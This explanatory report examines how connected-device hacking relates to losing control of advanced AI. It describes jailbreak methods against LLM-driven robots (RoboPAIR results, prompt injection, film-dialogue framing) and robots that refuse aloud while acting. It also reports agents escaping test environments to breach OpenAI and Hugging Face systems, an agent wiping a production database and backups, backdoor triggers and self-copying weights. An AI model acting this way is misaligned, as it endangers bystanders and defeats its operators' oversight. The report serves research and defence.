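# Connected-device security and the risk of losing control of advanced AI

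## What device security and loss of control mean

Connected-device security means keeping networked machines, such as cars, drones, factory controllers and robots, under the control of the people entitled to direct them. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. In both a security failure and a loss of control, the right people no longer command the machine. Whether a hacked car is a small, early case of a runaway AI depends on exactly what the two have in common.

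A pharmacy might use a wheeled robot to deliver prescriptions to nearby homes, with an onboard AI system planning the route. The pharmacy is the robot's operator, the organisation entitled to direct it. A stranger might break into the robot's network connection and drive it into traffic. Or the robot might, with nobody interfering, cut over a railway crossing that the pharmacy had ruled out, because the crossing saves four minutes. Or the robot might work perfectly for five years, while the pharmacy lets its drivers go and the software takes over deciding which patients get their medicine first. When the manager then wants to change the order, nobody on the staff knows how the software sets it or could run deliveries by hand for a week.

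The hijack is unauthorised control, because an outsider commands the robot without the right to do so. The trip over the railway is an uninstructed action, one that neither the operator nor an attacker told the system to take. An uninstructed action is a control incident if it is significant and breaks the operator's limits. The pharmacy's staff experienced a small version of passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and can no longer effectively oversee or reclaim them.

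### The parts of a connected device, and what security protects

A connected device has sensors or actuators and accepts commands or updates over a network. The robot's sensors (cameras, wheel counters and a satellite receiver) measure the street and the robot's position. The controller, an on-board computer, combines those measurements with the current order and computes the next action. The actuators (the wheel motors, brakes and lid lock) carry out that action. A command channel brings in orders from outside, such as an address or an instruction to halt, and an update channel brings in new software for the controller.

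An attacker who gets into the command channel can misuse the robot for as long as the access lasts. The update channel is usually more valuable to an attacker, because a false update changes how the robot responds to every later command and can change a whole fleet at once if one server supplies it. An attacker can also feed the sensors a fake satellite signal without touching either channel, and the controller will then steer towards the wrong place even though it is working correctly.

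Security engineers traditionally name three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, here the patients' addresses and prescriptions. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, software or commands without authorization. Availability means that the device and its channels work when the operator needs them. A leaked address list is a serious breach of privacy, but most of the physical danger from a machine that moves among pedestrians comes from failures of integrity and availability. A forged brake command, for example, can break someone's leg. Availability also covers the stop command, the remote instruction that halts a robot or the whole fleet. If the operator cannot get that command through, security has failed and, at least for the moment, nobody at the pharmacy can stop the machine.

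Proving identity is different from having authorisation. Suppose each order from the pharmacy's dispatcher carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the robot can check. A valid signature proves that the dispatcher's key signed the order, but not who was using the key. Whether the dispatcher may unlock the lid depends on the authorisation rules, which list who may do what. A thief with a stolen key passes the identity check and can then do everything the dispatcher is allowed to do. Least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs, limits the harm. If the dispatcher's key can only be used to send addresses, a thief who steals it can't use it to unlock the lid.

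The railway crossing is a harder case for these mechanisms because no impostor is involved. The route planner is genuine software running on the pharmacy's own robot, and its job is to move the wheels, but it did not have permission to use that crossing. If the pharmacy had built the ban into the motor controller, the controller would have blocked the command, whereas a ban written only into the planner's instructions would work only as long as the planner followed it. Identity checks help very little here. Much of the later argument about AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions through tools, software or machines, with limited human supervision) depends on how many of their limits exist only as written instructions.

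### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, provides the most widely reviewed definition of loss of control. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

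That wording excludes the hijacking, however much damage it does, because the stranger controls the robot. It also excludes the trip over the railway if the robot halts when the pharmacy tells it to, since regaining control took only one message. The pharmacy's forgotten know-how is excluded because a footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control, in which the system itself works against human control. The footnote sets aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying too much on AI.

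According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity can come from a person who deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control. The more common worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or operators intend. In one experiment Bengio and colleagues describe, a mismatch arose unintentionally. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Reaching that location and collecting the coin had coincided during training, so both were rewarded, and the agent had learned to reach the location.

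The deployment environment has three parts: how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI system has to networks and tools, and what permissions it holds. Security engineers already manage access and permissions every day. Security practice can therefore act directly on the deployment environment, one ingredient in the standard account of loss of control, but it mostly cannot act on another, the AI system's propensity.

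In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a looser definition in a thematic brief on AI agents and misalignment. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that the brief defines loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt an autonomous AI system. This definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent or hard to undo. The two definitions set different thresholds, but they hardly represent rival camps, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

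Where the threshold for loss of control is set affects how real events are classified. According to the panel's page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the activity has since stopped. The incident probably doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people regained control. It arguably meets the panel's definition, because whatever control OpenAI had over the agents was not reliable. The panel calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in November 2026, when Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that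 "significant loss of control events" were already happening. These descriptions differ much more over the threshold than over the facts.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to avoid the single threshold by grading loss of control. They had first looked for a settled definition and found none, either in AI or in older safety-critical industries. In cybersecurity the phrase can mean unauthorised access to personal data. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, or a remote pilot being unable to command a drone. In defence it can mean an adversary taking over an autonomous weapon, which is plainly unauthorised control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count an AI system deviating from rules its operators set as loss of control, which would seem to include the robot on the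 railway crossing. Device security and loss of control therefore look like one problem partly because a defence official can use "loss of control" to mean a hijacking, while an AI researcher can use it to mean a machine that nobody is steering.

Their scale has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Along these axes they distinguish three degrees:

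- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity.

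The robot on the railway crossing is a deviation, assuming no train was coming. Bounded loss of control would need something like the same flawed planner running freight yards and ambulance dispatch across a country, with engineers needing weeks to remove it. The scale is useful for describing such differences, but its basis is weak. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on arbitrary axes from 0 to 100, used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so passive loss of control has no proper place on the chart. The axes record how severe and persistent an event is, but not who or what caused it. A hijacked fleet could sit at the same point as a misaligned one, so the scale doesn't show whether the two are the same kind of problem.

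### An early attempt to treat the two together

Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about losing control of machines back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was an early and influential text that discussed this worry alongside security. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The article treats security and control as separate research areas, each concerned with a way an AI system can fail. Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control means keeping meaningful human control over a system after it begins to operate, which the article sums up as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

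In the near term, the two areas barely overlap. The security agenda covers exploitable bugs, intrusion detection and malware, while the control agenda covers questions such as how a self-driving car should return control to its driver.

Russell and colleagues return to the same headings for the long term, where the areas overlap. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because a deactivated system completes nothing. It also has a reason to seek more resources and freedom of action, which help with nearly any task. If nobody solves these problems, Russell and colleagues suggest, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems. Security engineers would then have to use their tools to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders.

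The article discusses the two problems under separate headings and does not claim they are the same. It introduces containment as a fallback for when work on specifying the right behaviour and on control has failed. It leaves open whether containment can work in general, and suggests that designing a system and its container together might succeed where containing an arbitrary system does not.

### Four questions in place of one

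Asking whether device security and loss of control are "continuous or separable" combines at least four questions: whether they have the same cause, whether they lead to harm by the same route, whether evidence about one counts as evidence about the other, and whether the same remedies work for both. Here, the continuity claim is that they are alike in at least one of these respects, and the separability claim is that they differ in at least one. The two claims are compatible. Someone can hold that the causes are unrelated but the remedies largely coincide, and two people who disagree about "continuity" may have different questions in mind.

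The robot's three failures seem to have very different causes, although such causes can overlap. The hijack needs a person with a motive and a weakness in a channel. The trip over the railway needs neither, and may come from a planner whose training rewarded punctual deliveries and little else. The pharmacy's dependence came from ordinary cost-cutting. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person could direct an AI system to undermine human control, and Stix and colleagues include malfunctions without misalignment among the possible triggers of loss of control. Real incidents can also have two causes at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, but it also raises a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal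 what they do.

The cases group differently by how they cause harm. A stranger's forged order and the planner's own bad decision both pass through the controller to the same motors, and from there the hijack and the uninstructed action are the same problem, endangering a pedestrian in the same way. The pharmacy's dependence arose differently, through redundancies and expired driving licences, while every command the robot received was valid.

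The robot's owner could most easily go wrong by treating evidence of security as evidence that the planner behaves well, or the reverse. If the pharmacy hires a firm to attack the robot's command channel and the firm fails to get in, that is evidence that the robot can keep strangers out. It is almost no guide to what the planner will do when roadworks close the usual pavement, and a year of faultless routes is equally little guide to the strength of the keys. The two kinds of test also differ in how far they can be trusted. A lock behaves the same way in an inspection as in a burglary, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected beforehand. This hardly matters for a simple route planner, but it might matter a great deal for a highly capable agent.

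The remedies for poor device security and loss of control overlap more than the causes do. A speed limiter in the motor controller, which no software message can override, protects pedestrians from both the stranger and the planner, and the pharmacy need not know in advance which of them it will face. Least privilege also helps with both problems, and Stix and colleagues explicitly borrow it from security as a way to reduce the threat of loss of control. Other remedies address only one problem: new keys shut out the stranger but don't change the planner's behavior, and better training can improve that behavior but doesn't keep the stranger out. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that that summer's incidents revived an old division between researchers who concentrate on making systems reliably pursue the intended objectives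 and those who concentrate on external control and security. Neither approach would give the pharmacy back its drivers. For that, it would have to pay a few people to stay in practice at work the robot does better on most days.

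## How outsiders take control of connected devices

A stranger who wants to drive a pharmacy's robot into traffic first needs a way in. Over the past decade, attackers and security researchers have broken into connected devices through unchanged factory passwords, remote-access services that came with the product, and vehicle entertainment systems that shared a network with the brakes. In 2025, researchers published a flaw that could let a compromised robot take over another. Robots that take orders in ordinary language have added another way in, because people can talk some of them into doing harm.

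### Default passwords and botnets

Many cheap cameras and routers leave the factory with the same username and password on every unit, and many owners never change them. In 2016 a program called Mirai scanned the internet for such devices, tried known default passwords and installed itself wherever one worked. Each infected device then helped look for more. The infected devices formed a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked it for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections. By the end of February 2017 about 100,000 remained, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The researchers linked Mirai's passwords to 84 devices or vendors, so the fault lay more with common industry practice than with any one company.

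Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with so much traffic that it can't serve its legitimate users. The hosting company OVH reported attacks above 1 terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. If all 600,000 devices had taken part, each would have needed to send less than 2 megabits per second, about as much as one video stream. A camera can send that much while it keeps filming, so its owner has little reason to notice.

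Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, and variants soon followed. Nearly a decade later, the biggest botnets still consisted of household devices. Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024, usually infected devices through weak passwords or outdated software, according to TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected*. In October 2025 its operators used it to launch an offshoot, Kimwolf, which Krebs on Security (2026) reports could infect devices behind the protection of a home network. Changing the router's password was no longer enough to protect them. Kimwolf often reached these devices through residential proxy networks, commercial services that route strangers' traffic through household devices, sometimes without the owners' knowledge. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) puts the number of infected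 Android devices at more than 2 million, most of them off-brand televisions. In late 2025 the botnet produced a 35-second attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about thirty times the OVH record.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes a court-authorised operation against the servers used to control them. Prosecutors said the botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

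It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the March operation the likely reason. But the timing fits badly, because Cloudflare counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves only 130 for the first quarter. They increased about sixfold in the three months right after the operation, and even the third-quarter figure is nearly double the first-quarter one. Cloudflare also saw attackers shift during those months from botnet floods to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the count of large attacks is only a rough guide to botnet strength. Another botnet seems to have grown meanwhile. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*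 reports a count by Qrator Labs of 13.5 million devices in the largest botnet, up from 1.33 million about a year earlier. Qrator sells protection against such attacks, so its figure deserves some caution.

### Through the maker's servers, and from the radio to the brakes

Most home routers block connections from outside, so robot vacuums, cameras and similar devices usually open a connection to the maker's server and keep it open. The owner's phone sends commands to the server, which passes them to the device. For each command, the server has to check whether the customer is allowed to control that device. If the maker gets that check wrong, an attacker could control any device the server can reach, without the owner's password or a visit to the house.

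Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, has shipped products with a remote-access flaw. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes an officially catalogued weakness in the company's Go1 robot dog, similar to a backdoor, that allowed remote surveillance without any login. Watching through a robot's cameras gives an outsider less control than steering it, but an owner could not have prevented it by choosing a better password, because the flaw was in the product line. The survey concludes that Unitree's serious flaws have affected its whole fleet.

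A flaw in a car's entertainment system can be dangerous because, in many cars, that system is connected to the machinery, often for ordinary reasons. For example, a stereo that gets louder as the car speeds up needs the speed reading, so engineers connect it to the network that carries that reading. Commands to the brakes may travel over the same network or a neighbouring one. Traditional car networks also have no way to verify who sent a message, so a brake controller acts on a well-formed command even if it comes from a hijacked stereo rather than the pedal's sensor.

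The 2015 research on a Jeep made this path famous. Two security researchers started from the entertainment system's mobile connection and reached the brakes and transmission without touching the car, and the manufacturer issued a recall. They didn't have to defeat the brakes' own electronics, which worked as designed, because the entertainment system could send commands to the brakes. The pharmacy's robot would have the same weakness if its map display could write to the motor controller.

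### A flaw that one robot could pass to another

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) took apart the G1, a humanoid robot that Unitree sells. They report in *Cybersecurity AI* that a flaw in the robot's Wi-Fi set-up, which its owner does over Bluetooth, gave an attacker complete control of its computer. Secret keys protected the set-up, but Unitree had built the same keys into every unit, so anyone who extracted them from one robot had them for all the others.

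*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that official records list the flaw in several Unitree product lines, including robot dogs and humanoids. Because the attack travels by radio, the survey raises the possibility that a hijacked robot could attack other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range, and those could attack more, with no further help from a person. Such an infection would probably spread more slowly than Mirai, which could try any address on the internet from anywhere, because it could only pass between robots that were close to each other. A robot kept alone in a flat would be fairly safe, but the infection could spread among fifty robots in a warehouse, and robots that walk between buildings could carry it with them.

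Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1 sent sensor readings and other data to two remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. In a separate test, they ran an AI agent on the robot and had it scout a target, which could be Unitree's own cloud service, and prepare an attack, but they did not launch one. Because a humanoid robot is also a computer on a building's network, an attacker may hijack it more to reach that network than to control its body.

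### Control by words

Some robots now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to turn spoken or written requests into plans. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak words a request so that the model complies anyway. Jailbreaking a robot can cause harmful movement, not just the harmful text a chatbot would produce, and the attacker doesn't have to break any password or encryption.

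In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues ran what became the standard experiments. They started from PAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one model writes a request, the target answers, a third model scores the answer from one to ten, and the first model uses the score to write a better request. PAIR did poorly on robots because it tended to elicit information rather than actions, or code with commands that the robot didn't have. Their version, RoboPAIR, gives the request-writing model a list of the robot's commands and adds a fourth model that scores whether the resulting code could run. The loop stops when both scores are high enough or after ten rounds.

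Robey and colleagues tested three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, an NVIDIA language model for self-driving. They could partly inspect the GPT-4o planner they attached to the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. They could only talk to Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They tried to make each system do seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, with five attempts at each. The table gives the number of successes out of 35 for each system.

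| Method of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same request after a refusal, with the incriminating details left out | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Direct request inside a hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The second row is more troubling than RoboPAIR's perfect scores, because leaving out a few details was almost as effective as the automated attack. Robey and colleagues suggest this happens because whether a movement is harmful depends on the surroundings. Walking forward one metre is harmless unless somebody is standing there, so a model can't learn to refuse that movement the way it learns to refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

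The experiments don't show that strangers could do all this to a robot in the street. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car moved. In the bomb-delivery test, the Go2 walked a metre and sat down, but it carried no bomb. The researchers gave it commands through its phone app, so they already had access to the command channel and were closer to malicious customers than to outsiders. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) objects that attacks like RoboPAIR need a lot of computation and significant access to the target model. That is true of the Dolphins test but fits the Go2 less well, since a hand-written template worked there in 31 of 35 attempts. However, the researchers had first extracted the robot's hidden instructions.

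Outsiders with no access to the app can also use prompt injection, placing written instructions where the robot's camera will see them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that having a second model compare the robot's plan with the original command substantially reduces such attacks. The review also notes that many jailbreaks produce harmful-looking plans that fail because the code calls commands that don't exist or the robot can't physically make the movement. Success rates based only on the text of a plan therefore overstate the danger.

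Other work from the same period had results similar to RoboPAIR's. The BadRobot study used spoken commands and a set of 230 malicious requests, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that all three robot-control frameworks it names were susceptible. *SoK* (2026), another review, notes that robots in this research may refuse aloud but carry out the action anyway, which would mislead a supervisor who was listening to the robot but not watching it.

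*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), an article republished by the Oxford Martin School in June 2026, describes tests that Barez, a researcher at the school, carried out with American colleagues. He writes that the robots refused blunt commands to hurt someone but complied when the team presented the request as film dialogue, and that a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive. The article doesn't report the number of trials or the success rates, and its examples closely resemble those of 2024. Barez also co-authored *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the jailbreaking findings to earlier research cited in that paper. The article therefore probably shouldn't be counted as an independent replication.

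The newer *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how well several guardrails, which are external checks on what a robot's model plans to do, held up against five kinds of jailbreak, again with GPT-4o as the planner. All of them substantially lowered the share of attacks that ended in a hazard, to an average of 5.75% with the best one, RoboSafe. Another, RoboGuard, missed 82% of the attacks at first, yet only 24% ended in a hazard, because it also makes the robot revise its plan. These rates are for five known kinds of attack, and an attacker who studied a particular guardrail might do better.

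Stronger models haven't removed the problem by themselves. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a real robot arm and set it five tasks, and it produced the harmful outcome in all five. Three were requests to draw or write something offensive on a whiteboard, including a Nazi flag. The other two were ordinary requests that happened to endanger a bare computer memory module, one by wiping it with a wet tissue and the other by carrying a cup of water over it. With one trial per task, the experiment shows that these failures occur on real hardware but gives little idea how often. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a larger simulated test of 92 tasks. Astra caused harm 11.23% of the time on its own and never when a separate model checked the task and each proposed action. The same checks reduced GPT-6 Luna's harm rate from 61.23% to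 12.68%.

### Whoever holds the signing key

A jailbreak affects only the robot that receives it, but a software update can reach every robot of the same model in one night. Most makers protect updates with digital signatures, like those on the pharmacy dispatcher's orders. The maker signs each update with a private key. Each device holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, and installs any update whose signature passes the check.

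Whoever can use the private key can therefore replace the software on every device that trusts it, including the parts that enforce authorisation, limit speed or respond to a stop command. The signature looks the same whether the key holder is the maker, the maker acting under a government's orders, a dishonest employee or a thief. The pharmacy remains its robot's operator only as long as the right people hold the key, which the pharmacy has never seen.

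Signatures are still a large improvement on the G1's Bluetooth set-up, in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that each robot contained the secret that protected all the others. If updates are signed, someone who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to forge an update. An attacker would instead have to get the private key from wherever the maker keeps it.

Most devices would be worse off without remote updates. Aisuru often infected devices through outdated software, and a camera that nobody can update keeps its flaws until somebody throws it away. But a system that lets a maker repair a million devices quickly could also let an attacker take them over quickly, so the maker has to protect it.

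The people who ran the botnets had a similar arrangement. A few servers sent orders to more than three million devices, so the authorities could go after those servers instead of the individual devices. Some criminals have adapted. TechRadar reports that a newer program called Aeternum publishes its orders on a public blockchain, which leaves no central server for the police to seize.

### Why makers underinvest in security

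A customer comparing two cameras can see the price, the picture quality and a few reviews, but not whether the maker will still fix flaws in three years. A maker that spends more on security has to charge for something customers can't check, and it may lose sales to one that spends nothing. If enough buyers choose by price, the maker has little reason to keep spending more on security.

Buyers can rarely check a device's security themselves. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a companion assessment of the G1, required taking the robot apart, analyzing its files and programs, observing its network traffic and working on its encryption. A pharmacy would not do that before buying a delivery robot. Even experts could be misled by a first impression. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have observed in commercial robotics, yet every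 unit has the same keys. Unitree evidently put effort into security, so cost-cutting can't fully explain what the researchers found.

The other reason is that much of the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale. When a hijacked television joins an attack, its owner may lose nothing, while the company under attack bears the cost. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) cites authorities who say that some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars to the attacks and the repairs. Economists call such a cost an externality. Neither the television's buyer nor its seller has much reason to pay to prevent it, which is part of the case for device-security laws.

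This argument is stronger for televisions than for cars, because a hijacked car endangers its own driver, and the Jeep's manufacturer had to issue a recall. Robots are somewhere in between, because a delivery robot is as likely to hit a passer-by as its owner. Barez points out that existing liability law is untested for such injuries. The user who gave the order, the company that built the body or the one that trained the model might have to pay. Until regulators settle this, he argues, market pressure will favour fast deployment over careful engineering.

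### Where the purpose comes from

In each of these hijackings, real or staged, a person chose the goal. Aisuru's operators and their customers issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to Help Net Security, and without those commands the infected televisions would not have attacked anything. The televisions had no goals of their own, and neither did the Jeep's brakes. A robot infected over Bluetooth would pass the infection on because somebody had written code to make it do so.

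Robots that run on language models fit this description slightly less well. When Robey and colleagues got the jailbroken Jackal to look for weapons, it went further than they had asked and suggested ways to hit people with desks and chairs, though the researchers had supplied the aim. No outsider had taken control of the arm that carried water over the memory module, and nobody involved wanted any damage. The arm was carrying out an ordinary request, and its planner missed the hazard. An investigator can expect that a person wanted a hijacking to happen, but cannot count on that when an AI agent breaks in somewhere by itself.

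## When the system itself is the source of the breach

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and, in some cases, got into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance distinguishes such events from ordinary hacking by who, if anyone, directed the agent's action.

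### What the agencies count as a control incident

The guidance's term "super intelligence", or SI, comes from the White House. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI control incident" need not involve anything superhuman.

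According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant either to define the task or to let people oversee it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

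The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident as US law defines it. One event can be both. If an AI agent breaks into another company's server, its operator has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include making payments, messaging outsiders and using physical actuators without authorisation, so the pharmacy robot's trip over the railway would qualify if it was significant enough.

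The key word in this definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an attacker uses prompt injection or has trained a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed. These may still be serious security incidents, but they count as hijackings.

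The October definition is narrower than two categories officials used earlier, because it leaves out whatever an operator or an attacker directed. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) describes guidance from May that used one category, "behavioral risks", for both agents that pursue goals in unintended ways and agents under an attacker's influence. NIST's slides *AI Incident Response Sketching Problem Space* separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes, but the second category included people's misuse of AI as well as malfunctions.

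### Hard cases

Suppose the pharmacy's planner reads the city's roadworks page before each trip. If a stranger has hidden an order on the page to use the railway crossing, that is a prompt injection, and the trip counts as instructed. If the city has listed the crossing as a footpath by mistake, no adversary is involved. Because the pharmacy had ruled out the crossing, the same trip is then uninstructed and could be a control incident. The planner may have handled both pages in much the same way. The classification depends on the intentions of whoever wrote the page, which can't be determined by inspecting the robot.

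An instruction written in good faith for someone else is harder to classify. An installation guide might include a step telling human readers to switch off a protection before they begin, and an agent that reads the guide might do it. The guide's author is neither the operator nor an adversary. Under a literal reading of the definition, the action is uninstructed, even though the agent was following an instruction.

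A breach can also result partly from an attacker's aim and partly from the agent's own. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to retrieve a file, and the agent disables a monitor to get it. The attacker wanted the theft but may never have thought of the monitor. The National Law Review's test is whether the agent departed from its mandate. In this case, the attacker had already replaced the mandate with the planted instruction, and the agent went beyond that instruction.

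In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own rights on someone else's behalf. In the classic example, a user of a shared computer asked a compiler, a program that translates code, to write some of its output to the file that held the computer's billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The computer had checked the compiler's right to write to the file when it should have checked the user's.

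AI agents can easily become confused deputies, since they often have broad rights and take requests in ordinary language. If the pharmacy's planner can unlock the lid and reads customers' text messages, a thief could text it a plausible reason to open the lid early. If the planner complies, the lid receives a valid command from a legitimate program. The definition treats this as an ordinary security incident because the thief directed the action. But if the message came from an impatient customer who only wanted her own prescription, and the open lid exposed everyone else's, the term "adversarial source" would hardly fit her. The usual security remedy works in both cases. The planner passes on the requester's rights with the request, and the lid opens only if those rights allow it.

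A backdoored model has a hidden response to a trigger. Someone who tampered with the planner's training data might have taught it to unlock the lid whenever it sees a certain sticker. The agencies treat the unlocking as instructed, though the instruction may be years old. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) divides failures in a similar way, listing backdoors and poisoned data as intentional failures, and unauthorised decisions as unintentional ones. A backdoor, unlike a misaligned tendency, is put there on purpose, but the two may look alike to the operator because both are dispositions that came out of training and that the operator doesn't know about.

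If someone steals a model, the model is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the thief then orders it to attack a bank, that attack is also instructed. The definition is harder to apply when the stolen model does something the thief didn't want, because nobody directed the action, but the limits it broke were set by someone with no right to set them. An agent that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company is both the thief and the stolen property. Under the guidance, operators should pay particular attention to the channels through which such copying could happen.

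The definition fits best when an agent comes across unsecured access while pursuing the goal it was given. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, distinguishes an agent's permissions from its task. A purchasing agent may be technically able to place orders when its job is only to compare prices. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a more damaging case from May 2026. An agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, found during routine work that its credentials didn't match, and it wiped the company's entire production database and the backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

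If PocketOS had set no explicit limit on deletions, an investigator would have to say that the agent broke an implicit one, that routine work shouldn't destroy the business's data. That is reasonable in this case, but after nearly any accident an operator can name some implicit policy that the agent broke. If "implicit" is read loosely, ordinary software errors would count as control incidents.

### When investigators cannot tell

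All of these classifications assume that somebody knows why the agent acted. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an objection from an expert at BeyondTrust. During an incident, investigators usually don't know what the agent was trying to do. They have an account, its permissions and a list of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in that question, but the difficulty is real.

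An investigator could replay the episode without the suspicious web page to see whether the agent does the same thing. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop identified two obstacles, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, and ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts may miss a prompt injection. The investigator might therefore need dozens of replays with the page and dozens without it, as well as a complete record of what the agent had read. The agencies ask operators to keep tamper-resistant logs of an agent's actions and reasoning. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, as Eurasia Review points out, because a fluent explanation may not match the network records.

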